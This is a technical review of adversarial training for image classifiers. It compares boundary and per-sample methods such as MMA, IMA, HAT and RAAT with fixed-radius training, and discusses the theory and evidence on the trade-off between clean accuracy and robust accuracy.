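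Zhang, Xu and colleagues, who introduced FAT, made a similar argument about what they call cross-over mixture. As Bai and colleagues summarise it, strong attacks push training images well over the decision boundary and close to unaltered images, so the network has to learn different labels for very similar inputs. FAT stops the attack soon after the prediction changes, so they too object to going past the boundary.

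Liang and colleagues trained networks at a series of fixed radii and found that each increase added less robust accuracy than the last, while clean accuracy kept falling. They attribute this to using the same radius for every image, which pushes images near the boundary furthest into the other class. The results fit this explanation, but a larger radius also makes the task harder for every other image, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

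The argument about excess margin applies more widely. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022), in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, found that adversarial training moves the boundary further than necessary along certain adversarial directions, and argued that this hurts accuracy. Suppose an image needs a margin, the distance to the boundary in a given direction, of 8/255. If training raises the margin to 20/255 in the attack direction, the extra 12/255 adds nothing to robust accuracy at 8/255 but may include images of another class. According to *HALO* (2025), their method, HAT, adds a training example in the same direction as the adversarial example but twice as far from the image, and gives it the label that a standard network predicts for the adversarial example.

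Boundary training can produce excess margin even with short perturbations, because the small shifts it makes to the boundary can add up over many epochs. The cap or threshold largely determines how far the boundary moves. MMA training with a threshold of 32/255 is designed to produce margins four times the usual test radius.

Another argument is that increasing the smallest margin can reduce the average one. To classify every training image correctly, a network has to bend its boundary around the hardest images, which can bring the boundary closer to many others. Liang and colleagues describe the average margin as falling throughout standard training, until many training and test images lie near the boundary, and Mickisch and colleagues measured a similar decline. Raising the average again may mean misclassifying some of the hardest images. This would affect any method that enlarges margins,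 including boundary training. However, the decline under standard training does not prove that a network cannot have both a high average margin and high clean accuracy.

### Shorter perturbations under the same cap

If a boundary method caps its perturbations at the radius used in fixed-radius training, it never moves an image further than fixed-radius training does, even when the attack overestimates the margin. Any harm from moving images too far should therefore be smaller with the boundary method.

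However, the comparison covers only the length of the perturbation in one training step. The perturbations grow with the margins, and some boundary methods use much higher caps, such as 2.6 with SuperDeepFool. Even if a perturbation is shorter than in fixed-radius training, it may still lower clean accuracy compared with no perturbation.

### How far apart the classes are

The overlap argument depends on images of different classes being close together. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) tested this by measuring the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image of a different class. The table gives the smallest distances they found, converted to units of 1/255. Restricted ImageNet contains a subset of ImageNet's classes.

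| Dataset | Typical attack radius | Closest pair of training images | Closest test and training image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 25.5 | 188 | 207 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 54 | 56 |
| SVHN | 8 | 24 | 28 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 1.3 | 46 | 57 |

The figures exclude a handful of duplicates and very noisy images. In every row, the distances are more than twice the attack radius, so the permitted regions around training images of different classes do not overlap.

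On CIFAR-10, no test image is closer than 56 levels to a training image of another class. A network could therefore correctly label every point within 8 levels of every training image without misclassifying any test image as a result. The deer in Balaji and colleagues' example may be realistic images, but they are not in the test set. Fixed-radius training must therefore reduce clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 through how the network labels points more than 8 levels from any training image.

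These distances are weaker evidence about ℓ2 methods such as DDN. The closest pair of CIFAR-10 training images differs by 54 levels in at least one colour value, or 0.212 on the scale from 0 to 1. This guarantees an ℓ2 distance of at least 0.212, and half of that is well below the usual radius of 0.5. Real images differ in many values, so the ℓ2 distances are probably much larger, but the table does not show this.

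Yang and colleagues also proved that a classifier can be both accurate and robust when classes are well separated. Suppose that any two inputs of different classes are at least 2r apart, and that the classifier assigns each input to the class with the nearest member. An unaltered input is at distance zero from its own class and at least 2r from every other. If an attacker moves it by less than r, it is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the prediction cannot change.

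However, building this classifier requires knowing every possible member of each class. With only the training images, the same rule becomes a nearest-neighbour classifier, which does poorly on photographs when it compares raw pixel values. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only the images in the datasets and did not prove that perfect accuracy and robustness are possible on all images of these kinds. They expect images very close to another class to be too rare to affect test results much.

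Their experiments suggest that the difficulty lies in generalising from training images to new ones. After fixed-radius training on CIFAR-10, their network correctly classified 99.8% of unaltered training images and 93.5% of those under a PGD attack, so it was able to meet nearly all the requirements of training. On test images, the figures were 83.5% and 43.5%. A network with standard training correctly classified 93.8% of unaltered test images.

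Dropout, a standard technique that switches off random parts of the network during training, recovered some of the lost accuracy. On SVHN, it raised clean accuracy after fixed-radius training from 91.7% to 93.1% and robust accuracy from 54.2% to 57.9%. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 83.5% to 85.2%, but robust accuracy fell slightly. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also argues that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and it emphasises the amount of training data.

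All of this weakens the argument that overlap makes a loss of clean accuracy inevitable. Boundary training could still reduce clean accuracy, because it also adjusts the boundary using a limited number of images and may misplace it in the gaps between them.

### Increasing-Margin Adversarial training

A different defence of boundary training is that samples on both sides push against the boundary, so their pushes may cancel. Ma and Liang (2020), in *Increasing-Margin Adversarial (IMA) Training to Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, built a training method around this idea. IMA stores one radius per training image. The radius starts at one small step, such as an ℓ2 length of 0.03 on CIFAR-10. Each epoch then works as follows:

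1. For each image that the network classifies correctly, run 20 steps of PGD within the stored radius.
2. If the network classifies every point along the attack's path correctly, create no perturbed copy of the image.
3. Otherwise, take the two neighbouring points between which the prediction changes, and use bisection to find the boundary between them.
4. Update the weights using the loss on all unaltered images and the loss on the boundary points, which keep their original labels. Each part has a weight of one half in the experiments.
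5. After the epoch, adjust the radii. If the attack found a boundary point, the new radius is halfway between the old radius and the distance to that point. If not, the radius grows by one step, up to a cap.

For an image with a margin of 0.50, the radius grows from 0.03 to 0.51 in 16 steps. The attack then reaches the boundary for the first time, and the radius shrinks to 0.505. If training later moves the boundary to 0.52, the attack fails again and the radius starts growing again. Unlike DDN training, IMA does not use perturbations that stop short of the boundary, so when an image's stored radius is smaller than its margin, IMA trains only on the unaltered image.

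Ma and Liang picture each radius as a ball that expands around its image until it meets the ball of an image from another class. Boundary points from both classes then lie in the same place with opposite labels. For one point from class i and one from class j, the combined loss is

−log Pᵢ − log Pⱼ = −log(Pᵢ · Pⱼ),

where Pᵢ and Pⱼ are the network's probabilities for the two classes at that place. For a given sum of the two probabilities, their product is largest when they are equal, so the loss is lowest when the decision boundary passes exactly through the points. With two classes, the combined loss is 1.386 at probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and 1.427 at 0.6 and 0.4. Moving the boundary in either direction raises the loss, so it stays where it is. Ma and Liang call this an equilibrium.

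The analysis assumes that the attack places samples exactly on the boundary and that the loss on unaltered images is already at its minimum. Its most important assumption is that the boundary points from the two classes have the same distribution along the boundary, so that each push meets an equal push from the other side. Ma and Liang describe IMA as a heuristic that they did not derive from theory. They also do not address whether the boundary at which the pushes balance is the true one.

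They attribute the loss of clean accuracy to this difference. When an image's perturbation is longer than its distance to the true boundary, the perturbed image has the wrong label, and training on it pulls the network's boundary away from the true one. This happens when the training set contains no image of the other class that would stop the ball of allowed perturbations from growing. Such gaps in the training set are unavoidable in high dimensions. On a two-dimensional dataset with 20,000 training points, IMA placed the boundary almost midway between the classes. Fixed-radius training, with a radius about equal to the distance between the classes, left the boundary far from most points of one class.

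On Fashion-MNIST, the clean accuracy of one IMA run fell from 91.6% after 10 epochs to 89.0% after 60, while robust accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 2.0 rose from 11.5% to 47.6%. Standard training showed no such gradual decline on held-out images, and Ma and Liang conclude that overestimated margins are the only possible explanation. This conclusion is too strong, because more images also get perturbed copies as the radii grow, and this change in the training data could lower clean accuracy by itself.

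IMA's clean accuracy depends only weakly on the cap. On CIFAR-10, raising the cap from 1 to 3 lowered clean accuracy from 89.4% to 88.1%, while the same change in MMA's threshold lowered it from 88.0% to 82.1%. Ma and Liang attribute IMA's smaller drop to better placement of its perturbed images. But IMA also gained less robustness. At a radius of 1.5, its robust accuracy with the higher cap was 23.1%, compared with 33.5% for MMA training, so IMA may have kept its clean accuracy mainly because it moved the boundary less.

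### When the pushes do not balance

Ma and Liang also considered the case where one class has more boundary points than the other in some region, which shifts the boundary towards the class with fewer. A one-dimensional example shows how large this shift can be.

In a one-dimensional example, all class A training samples lie at position 0 and all class B samples at position 1. At position t, the classifier gives class B a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻⁵⁽ᵗ⁻ᵇ⁾), so its decision boundary is at b, which is the only parameter training can change. When an attack moves a class A sample to the boundary, the sample's loss is 0.69, and moving the boundary to the right lowers this loss at a rate of 2.5 per unit of distance. For a class B sample at the boundary, moving the boundary to the left lowers the loss at the same rate.

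With one sample of each class, the two pushes on the boundary cancel. With three samples of class A and one of class B, the net push is 3 × 2.5 − 2.5 = 5 to the right. The attack moves the samples to the new boundary after every update, so this push does not weaken as the boundary approaches the class B sample.

A cap on the perturbations changes this. If the cap is 0.5 and the boundary has moved past 0.5, the perturbed class A samples stay at 0.5, on the correct side, and push less and less. The boundary settles where their combined push has fallen to 2.5:

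3 × 5/(1 + e⁵⁽ᵇ⁻⁰·⁵⁾) = 2.5, which gives b ≈ 0.82.

The next table shows where the decision boundary ends up under three kinds of training. Like DDN training, the boundary method trains only on perturbed samples.

| Class A samples to class B samples | Unaltered samples only | Fixed radius 0.5 | Boundary training, cap 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 to 2 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
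| 3 to 1 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.82 |

When the classes have equal numbers of samples, all the methods leave the boundary in the middle. When the numbers are unequal, boundary training moves it further towards the sparser class than fixed-radius training does, even though its perturbations are never longer. Fixed-radius training moves the class B sample past the boundary, where its loss is higher and its push can approach 5. Boundary training stops the sample at the boundary, which limits its push to 2.5. A shorter perturbation therefore gives an outnumbered sample less influence over the boundary's position.

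The training samples are still on the correct side in every row, so the damage would appear only on test data. Suppose the test samples scatter around 0 for class A and 1 for class B, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and class A is three times as common. The best possible boundary is then at 0.54, slightly closer to class B, and misclassifies 0.5% of samples. The boundaries in the last row misclassify 0.8%, 2.0% and 4.7%. The boundary should move slightly towards the sparser class, but boundary training moves it much too far.

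With a cap of 0.8, the boundary would settle at 1.08, past the class B sample, so the classifier would misclassify it. *Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness* (2019) describes this failure in training with minimum ℓ2 perturbations, where several samples of one class can push the boundary past a lone neighbour of another. Combining the method with a second form of adversarial training, called Half-Half, recovered much of the lost accuracy.

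Equal numbers of samples in each class do not guarantee a good boundary either. With a cap of 0.8 and one sample of each class, the pushes cancel at every position between 0.2 and 0.8, so a boundary that starts at 0.3 stays there. IMA helps to centre the boundary in two ways. The loss on unaltered samples is lowest when the boundary is in the middle, and the two radii start small and grow at the same rate, so the balls tend to meet halfway.

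Unlike this classifier, a deep network can bend its boundary around a lone sample and keep classifying it correctly, though probably with a small margin. The example shows how boundary training can lower clean accuracy, but not how often it does so on images.

### What theory proves about the trade-off

A better training method might still avoid these problems, unless every robust classifier must lose some clean accuracy. Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues proved in 2019 that this loss is unavoidable for one artificial distribution. In it, one strong feature of each input usually indicates the correct class. Many other features are each only weakly correlated with the class, but together they predict it very reliably.

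Suppose, for example, that a classifier can use one strong feature that is right 95% of the time and 3,071 weak features, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.05 for one class and −0.05 for the other. The average of the weak features identifies the class 99.7% of the time. But an ℓ∞ attacker who can change every feature by 0.1 can reverse all their means, and the average then almost always gives the wrong class. A classifier that uses only the strong feature can resist this attack, but its clean accuracy is limited to 95%. The same tradeoff would apply to training at the decision boundary, because a perturbation of about 0.05 per feature moves a typical sample to the boundary of the averaging classifier, where the weak features no longer indicate its class.

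Yang and colleagues object that the classes in real image datasets are separated, unlike those in this distribution, and that the proof requires a perturbation at least twice the weak features' mean. But a finite sample from this distribution would also look well separated, because two points from opposite classes would typically differ by about 5 in at least one weak feature, 50 times the attacker's limit. Measured distances between images therefore cannot rule out that image classifiers rely on many weak features in this way.

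Edgar Dobriban and colleagues later proved that when classes have Gaussian distributions, an imbalance in their sizes can prevent any one classifier from having both the lowest clean error and the lowest robust error. But Adel Javanmard and Mohammad Mehrabi proved that this conflict can become much weaker when the data has a simple, low-dimensional structure.

Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, proved a more general trade-off. They consider two classes and an ℓ2 attacker with radius r, and compare every classifier with the Bayes classifier, the one with the lowest possible error on unaltered inputs. They call the difference in error the excess risk. To within a factor of two, a classifier's excess risk under attack equals the sum of two quantities:

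- its excess risk on unaltered inputs
- the share of inputs from which an attacker can reach a change in the prediction.

Clean and robust accuracy can conflict where a small region of one class lies inside the territory of the other. If the classifier keeps the region, inputs within r of its edges are vulnerable, which adds roughly r to the robust error. If it erases the region, it misclassifies the inputs there, which adds roughly hᵝ⁺¹, where h is the region's width and β measures how smoothly the class probabilities change. With β = 1 and r = 0.01, erasing adds less robust error for regions narrower than about 0.1, ignoring constant factors. The classifier with the best clean accuracy would keep many of these regions. Overriding the lone class B sample in the earlier example is a crude version of such an erasure.

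The main theorem gives the lowest excess risk under attack that any method can guarantee when its excess risk on unaltered inputs must stay below a given limit. The guarantee must hold for every distribution that meets the theorem's conditions. The table shows one case, with plenty of data, r = 0.01, β = 1, and a moderate share of inputs whose most likely classes are almost equally probable. Its values again omit constant factors, so only their relative sizes matter.

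| Limit on clean excess risk | Guaranteed excess risk under attack |
|---|---|
| 0.001 or less | 0.10 |
| 0.008 | 0.05 |
| 0.032 or more | 0.032 |

In this case, giving up a few points of clean accuracy cuts the excess risk under attack by about two thirds. Going beyond 0.032 does not reduce this risk further.

For a range of attack radii, no method can have both the best guaranteed clean error and the best guaranteed error under attack, even as the number of training samples n grows. The trade-off may be small, however. In a one-dimensional case with attack radius r = 1/√n, requiring the best clean rate multiplies the excess risk under attack by about n^(1/24), which is 1.6 for 50,000 samples, and both excess risks still shrink towards zero. The theorem also concerns the worst distributions that meet its conditions, so an easier distribution may have no trade-off.

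Image data does not fit those conditions well. The theorem requires inputs to occur throughout the space of possible values, with a density that never falls below a positive minimum. Almost every random combination of pixel values looks like noise, so most of that space contains no real photographs. The theorem also requires the class probabilities to change continuously from one class to the other, with some inputs whose class is truly uncertain. If image classes are separated by empty gaps, as Yang and colleagues argue, the narrow regions behind the trade-off may not exist.

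Another problem is that the range of radii over which the two guarantees conflict narrows as the number of dimensions grows. With β = 1, the conflict arises for radii well above n^(−2/(d+2)), where d is the number of input values, and well below 1. For CIFAR-10, with 3,072 values and 50,000 training images, the lower end is about 0.99, so the range is practically empty, and the usual ℓ2 radius of 0.5 is below it. The paper's experiments use simulated data with one or two features and a set of 569 breast tumour records with three measurements each.

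## Experiments on clean accuracy at comparable robustness

Adversarial training with a smaller fixed radius can also raise clean accuracy, so a per-sample method is useful only if it gives higher clean accuracy at the same robust accuracy. Suppose a per-sample method raises clean accuracy by 4 points and lowers robust accuracy by 3. If a smaller fixed radius gives the same 4-point gain but lowers robust accuracy by only 2, the per-sample method has no advantage.

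### The equal-robustness test

A fair test requires training several fixed-radius networks of the same design at different radii, attacking them all at the same radius, and plotting their clean accuracy against their robust accuracy. A per-sample method passes if its clean accuracy lies above the resulting curve at its own level of robust accuracy. IAAT passed a test of this kind, though only under PGD. Most papers compare their method with a single fixed-radius network, which shows which method is better only if one of the two is at least as good on both measures.

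Clean accuracy also varies by chance between training runs. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, trained the same Wide ResNet ten times on CIFAR-10 at a fixed radius of 8/255. Clean accuracy averaged 84.9% and varied by about 1.2 points, while robust accuracy averaged 50.8% and varied by 0.2 points. A radius of 8.8/255 gave 82.1% clean and 51.7% robust accuracy, and 9.6/255 gave 83.6% and 51.8%. A larger radius should not raise clean accuracy, so the increase from 82.1% to 83.6% is probably due to chance. A one-point gain in clean accuracy from a single training run is therefore weak evidence of a real improvement.

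Other training choices can also raise clean accuracy while lowering robust accuracy. Gowal and colleagues tried a version of PGD that maximizes the difference between the network's predictions on the perturbed and unaltered images, instead of maximizing the loss. Clean accuracy rose by 3.4 points and robust accuracy fell by 2.3, although every image still had the same perturbation radius. This is a loss of about 0.7 points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy gained, a useful ratio to compare with those of per-sample methods.

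### Changing only the boundary samples

In April 2026, Wang, Ye and colleagues tested how much the perturbations of boundary samples matter. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs with PGD at 8/255, leaving misclassified images unperturbed, as MMA training does. They counted a correctly classified image as a boundary sample if an attack could fool the network within a tenth of that radius (0.8/255).

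They then changed the perturbations of one group at a time. In the first pair of runs, they cut the boundary samples' perturbations to 0.8/255 or to zero and left the others at full size. In the second pair, they did the same to the correctly classified images that were not boundary samples.

Reducing the perturbations of boundary samples had almost no effect on robustness, but a suitable small perturbation improved clean accuracy. Reducing the perturbations of the other images made the network much less robust. Wang, Ye and colleagues concluded that the perturbations of boundary samples matter little for robustness and that large ones complicate the decision boundary without any benefit.

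However, the two groups probably differ greatly in size. A ResNet-18 that the same researchers trained at a fixed radius had 82.9% clean accuracy and 46.7% robust accuracy at 8/255, so about 36% of test images had margins between 0 and 8 levels. If those margins were spread evenly, only 3.6% of all images would lie within 0.8 levels of the boundary, and the other group would contain roughly 80%. Removing the perturbations from most of the training set is bound to reduce robustness, while changing a few percent of it may have little effect, however near the boundary those images are. A better control would be an equally large random group of correctly classified images.

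The effect on clean accuracy is more striking if the group really was this small. The effect supports the view that full-size perturbations of the images nearest the decision boundary do some harm.

The experiment used only one definition of "boundary", a margin of at most 0.8 levels, which is far narrower than the range in which per-sample methods reduce perturbations. With a cap of 8 levels, a minimum-norm method gives a perturbation smaller than the cap to every image with a margin below 8. If their margins were evenly spread, nine tenths of those images would fall outside the experiment's definition. When the researchers reduced the perturbations of such images, they cut them to 0.8 levels or zero, so an image with a margin of 5 levels never received a perturbation of 5.

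One of the four runs resembles minimum-norm training for a small part of the data. Cutting the boundary samples' perturbations to 0.8 levels takes them just past the boundary, because their margins are no larger than that. The result suggests that such training is harmless for these images, but it is not evidence about the rest. The experiment used only one dataset, one network and one norm. Defining boundary samples by the network's confidence or by the number of attack steps might also have selected different images.

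### Robust Alignment training

Wang, Ye and colleagues based a training method, RAAT, on this result. RAAT perturbs an image by the full 8 levels if the network withstands an attack of 0.8 levels, and by 0.8 levels otherwise. An image with a margin of 0.7 therefore gets a perturbation of 0.8, while one with a margin of 0.9 gets 8, where DDN would use about 0.9.

The method also adds a second loss, which follows from an idea about the network's internal representation of an image. Ordinary adversarial training pushes the network to respond to the altered image as it does to the original. Robust Alignment instead asks the representation to change in proportion to the perturbation, as long as the predicted class stays the same. If h(x) is the output of some layer, the goal is

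h(x + μδ) − h(x) = μ · (h(x + δ) − h(x)) for every μ from 0 to 1.

With μ = 0.5, for example, half the perturbation should produce half the change. The training procedure only approximates this. It makes two randomly cropped or flipped copies of an image, attacks both, and blends the results. The network's prediction for the blend should match its predictions for the two unattacked copies, blended in the same proportions.

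The table compares RAAT with training at a fixed radius and with Cons-AT, an earlier method that trains the model to make similar predictions on two attacked copies of an image but does not treat boundary samples differently. Robust accuracy is measured under AutoAttack at 8/255, and each figure is an average of three runs.

| Training | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18: clean | Robust | CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10: clean | Robust | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18: clean | Robust |
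|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed radius | 82.9% | 46.7% | 87.5% | 51.0% | 56.6% | 25.0% |
| Cons-AT | 83.4% | 47.7% | 86.9% | 50.8% | 58.5% | 25.4% |
| RAAT | 83.7% | 47.9% | 87.5% | 51.8% | 58.5% | 25.7% |

RAAT is at least as good as fixed-radius training on both measures in all three comparisons, so it passes the equal-robustness test. The gains are small, though, and clean accuracy barely changed on the Wide ResNet. On the ResNet-18s, Cons-AT achieves most of RAAT's improvement. For the ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, RAAT leads Cons-AT by only 0.3 points of clean accuracy and 0.2 of robust accuracy, about as much as the results vary between runs.

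An ablation study, which adds or varies parts of the method separately, gives more direct evidence about the perturbations. According to Wang, Ye and colleagues, the smaller perturbations for boundary samples and the second loss each improved both clean and robust accuracy. The gain in robustness is somewhat inconsistent with their first experiment, in which boundary samples' perturbations had almost no influence on robustness. Either the gain was small or it depends on other details of training, such as the treatment of misclassified images.

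They also varied the fraction of the radius that defines a boundary sample. A suitable fraction improved both accuracies. They suggest that the best fraction may differ between datasets, but they kept it at 0.1 in the main experiments. The third ablation varied the weight of the additional loss. RAAT and Cons-AT worked best with weights from 1 to 3, while TRADES and MART needed about 6 to 8, so comparing these methods at one shared weight would be unfair to some of them.

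### Misclassified and correctly classified images

In an earlier experiment, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020, *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*) trained an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 with PGD at 8/255. The network misclassified 13% of the unperturbed training images. The researchers took these images, about 6,500, as one group and an equal number of correctly classified images as another. They then retrained the network several times, changing the treatment of one group and using ordinary PGD training for all other images.

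| Change | Effect on robustness when applied to misclassified images | Effect when applied to correctly classified images |
|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | large fall | slight fall |
| A weak one-step attack instead of PGD | almost none | some fall |
| An extra loss for keeping the prediction stable | large rise | smaller rise |

The first row shows that leaving 13% of the training images unperturbed reduced robustness only slightly when those images were correctly classified, even though the experiment did not require them to be near the boundary. This matters for interpreting Robust Alignment, because the insensitivity that Wang, Ye and colleagues found may apply to any small group of correctly classified images.

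The large fall points to a different weakness in per-sample training. DDN, MMA and IAAT all leave misclassified images unperturbed or almost so. If this alone reduces robustness, a poor result for one of these methods does not show that its perturbations of boundary samples were too small. The second row suggests that fixing this weakness could take little extra compute, since misclassified images seem to need some perturbation but not a very accurate one.

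Wang, Zou and colleagues measured only robustness, so their experiment cannot show whether perturbing misclassified images lowers clean accuracy. Their robustness evidence is also limited because it comes from 20-step PGD.

The reliance on PGD matters most for the third row, because the extra loss became part of their method, MART, and networks trained with MART do much better under PGD than under stronger attacks. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (Yang, Kong and Kim, 2023) compared a MART network with a fixed-radius network of the same design. The MART network had 57.8% robust accuracy under PGD and 51.8% under AutoAttack, while the fixed-radius network had 57.5% and 54.0%. Gowal and colleagues saw a larger drop on a MART network trained with extra data, from 71.1% under PGD to 60.6% under their strongest attacks.

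### Adding boundary examples to full-size ones

*Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (Hameed and Buesser, 2022) uses boundary examples alongside full-size adversarial examples. While PGD perturbs an image, the method saves the first version that the network misclassifies. The attack then continues to the end as usual, and the network trains on both the saved version and the final one, each with the original label. This adds little computation, because the attack has to compute the intermediate images anyway.

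The researchers added these examples to two existing methods for reducing robust overfitting, the decline in robust accuracy when adversarial training goes on too long. Temporal ensembling penalises predictions that depart from a running average of the network's earlier predictions for the same image. Weight perturbation shifts the weights to raise the loss on images the network already fits well, then trains the shifted network. The table gives averages over five ResNet-18 runs, with robust accuracy measured under AutoAttack at 8/255.

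| Dataset | Base method | Clean, without boundary examples | Clean, with | Robust, without | Robust, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ensembling | 82.1% | 84.0% | 50.0% | 50.2% |
| | Ensembling and weight perturbation | 81.1% | 83.7% | 50.7% | 50.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Ensembling | 56.4% | 58.8% | 26.2% | 26.0% |
| | Ensembling and weight perturbation | 56.6% | 62.5% | 27.1% | 26.6% |
| SVHN | Ensembling | 89.2% | 91.6% | 45.8% | 45.4% |
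| | Ensembling and weight perturbation | 91.5% | 92.4% | 51.6% | 51.3% |

Clean accuracy rose in every row, by 0.9 to 5.9 points, and robust accuracy never fell by more than about half a point. On CIFAR-100, with both base methods, robust accuracy fell by less than 0.1 points for each point gained in clean accuracy. This is the clearest evidence here that examples at the decision boundary can improve clean accuracy when robustness is nearly equal.

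It is less clear whether the boundary examples help because they lie at the boundary. Adding a second, milder version of each image reduces the full-size perturbation's share of the training loss, and other mild examples might have had a similar effect. Hameed and Buesser tried adding the unaltered images instead, which also raised clean accuracy but lowered robust accuracy, so boundary examples seem better than unperturbed ones. A comparison with images perturbed by, say, half the radius would show whether finding the boundary matters.

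Unlike DDN and MMA training, their method also keeps every full-size perturbation. Their results are therefore evidence for training at the boundary, but not for removing perturbations that go past it.

### Helper examples beyond the radius

HAT, Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli's method for reducing excess margin, takes nearly the opposite approach and adds an example beyond the adversarial one. It extends the TRADES loss with a third term:

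L(x, y) + λ · KL(p(x), p(x + δ)) + γ · L(x + 2δ, y′).

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much the predictions p(x) and p(x + δ) differ, and y′ is the class that a separate network with standard training predicts for x + δ.

If an attack of 8 levels makes the standard network classify a photograph of a bird as a deer, HAT trains the new network to keep its prediction at 8 levels but to predict "deer" at 16 levels in the same direction. The decision boundary should then lie between 8 and 16 levels. TRADES alone would not penalise the network for extending the "bird" region well past 16 levels.

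Yang, Kong and Kim compared HAT with TRADES while developing their own method. The table shows their results under AutoAttack. In the last two rows, the comparison is with a TRADES-based recipe by Sylvestre-Alvise Rebuffi and colleagues, who trained on additional images.

| Dataset and network | TRADES: clean | TRADES: robust | HAT: clean | HAT: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | 85.9% | 54.3% | 87.0% | 54.6% |
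| CIFAR-100, WRN-34-10 | 62.2% | 29.1% | 60.4% | 29.4% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 91.6% | 51.1% | 91.7% | 51.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet-18 | 91.9% | 88.2% | 92.1% | 87.9% |
| CIFAR-10 with 500,000 extra photographs, WRN-28-10 | 90.5% | 60.6% | 91.5% | 61.0% |
| CIFAR-10 with 1 million generated images, ResNet-18 | 83.5% | 54.2% | 86.1% | 55.4% |

At comparable robustness, HAT improves clean accuracy by 1.0 to 2.6 points in all three CIFAR-10 comparisons. It does not raise clean accuracy on CIFAR-100, and the differences on SVHN and Fashion-MNIST are small. Ordinary fixed-radius training on CIFAR-10 had 87.0% clean and 54.0% robust accuracy in the same tests, and HAT had the same clean accuracy with slightly higher robustness. These results support the idea that excess margin lowers clean accuracy somewhat, but the size of the effect varies a lot.

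Yang, Kong and Kim's own method, ARoW, complicates the case for training less strongly on vulnerable images. It multiplies the second TRADES term by 2(1 − p_y), where p_y is the probability the model gives the correct class on the altered image. The factor is 1.6 for an image with a p_y of 0.2 and 0.2 for one with a p_y of 0.9, so the term gets eight times as much weight for the more vulnerable image.

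ARoW nevertheless reached 87.7% clean and 55.2% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, better than TRADES and HAT on both measures. Part of the gain came from smoothed labels, but without them ARoW still beat TRADES by 1.0 points in clean accuracy and 0.7 in robust accuracy. The researchers also trained each method with a range of values of λ, which trades clean accuracy for robustness much as the radius does. ARoW's whole tradeoff curve lay above those of TRADES and HAT, which is stronger evidence than a comparison of single networks.

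The extra pressure may be harmless because the second term pulls the prediction on the altered image towards the network's own prediction on the original, which is often uncertain for an ambiguous image. DDN and MMA training instead use the original label, with full certainty, as the target. A boundary sample may therefore tolerate a full-size perturbation better when the loss does not push the network towards a confident prediction.

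### MMA training under an ℓ∞ attack

Wang, Ye and colleagues also collected published results for many methods in one table, all for PreActResNet-18 networks (a variant of ResNet-18) and AutoAttack at 8/255. The fixed-radius network uses weight averaging, which means it is tested with a running average of its weights from training. GAIRAT and MAIL give boundary samples more weight in the loss. ReBAT is designed to reduce robust overfitting, and the last row shows ReBAT combined with RAAT.

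| Training | CIFAR-10: clean | Robust | CIFAR-100: clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed radius with weight averaging | 83.5% | 49.9% | 57.3% | 25.8% |
| MMA | 85.5% | 37.2% | 60.6% | 18.4% |
| GAIRAT | 78.7% | 37.7% | 52.0% | 19.8% |
| MAIL | 79.5% | 39.6% | 46.5% | 16.7% |
| ReBAT | 82.1% | 50.7% | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| ReBAT with RAAT | 82.8% | 51.7% | 56.9% | 28.1% |

On CIFAR-10, MMA training gains 2.0 points of clean accuracy over the fixed-radius network and loses 12.7 points of robust accuracy, or 6.3 points lost per point gained. On CIFAR-100, it gains 3.3 points and loses 7.4, or 2.2 per point. Both ratios are well above the 0.7 that Gowal and colleagues got on CIFAR-10 by changing the loss in PGD.

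Whether it is worth giving up some robust accuracy for higher clean accuracy depends on how often an attacker alters the inputs. If a fraction q of the images is adversarially perturbed, a network's overall accuracy is (1 − q) times its clean accuracy plus q times its robust accuracy. With these figures, the MMA network makes fewer mistakes than the fixed-radius network if q is below about 14% on CIFAR-10 or about 31% on CIFAR-100.

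But even a developer who expects few attacks has a better option on CIFAR-10. Balaji and colleagues' ResNet-18 had 94.2% clean accuracy with standard training and practically no robustness. A system that sent a random 25.4% of images to a network like that, and the rest to the fixed-radius network, would have

- clean accuracy of 0.254 × 94.2% + 0.746 × 83.5% = 86.2%
- robust accuracy of 0.746 × 49.9% = 37.2%.

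This matches the MMA network's robust accuracy and beats its clean accuracy by 0.7 points, without a new training method. On CIFAR-100, the same approach would match MMA training if the standard network had about 69% clean accuracy, and networks of this kind usually exceed that. The MMA results therefore fail the equal-robustness test by a wide margin.

Some of the gap comes from weight averaging, which added 1.4 points of robust accuracy in Gowal and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10. With the ResNet-18s from the earlier table, which were trained without averaging, the loss of clean accuracy falls to 3.7 on CIFAR-10 and 1.6 on CIFAR-100, both still more than twice 0.7.

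The table also mixes sources, because Wang, Ye and colleagues took the best figures they could find for each earlier method, whether from its original paper, a previous comparison or their own reproduction. They give the same CIFAR-100 results for MMA training in another table, where the network is listed as an ordinary ResNet-18, so one of the two network labels is probably wrong. They also don't state the threshold d_max used for the MMA figures. Still, the pattern resembles the one that Fakorede and colleagues found when they trained both kinds of network themselves.

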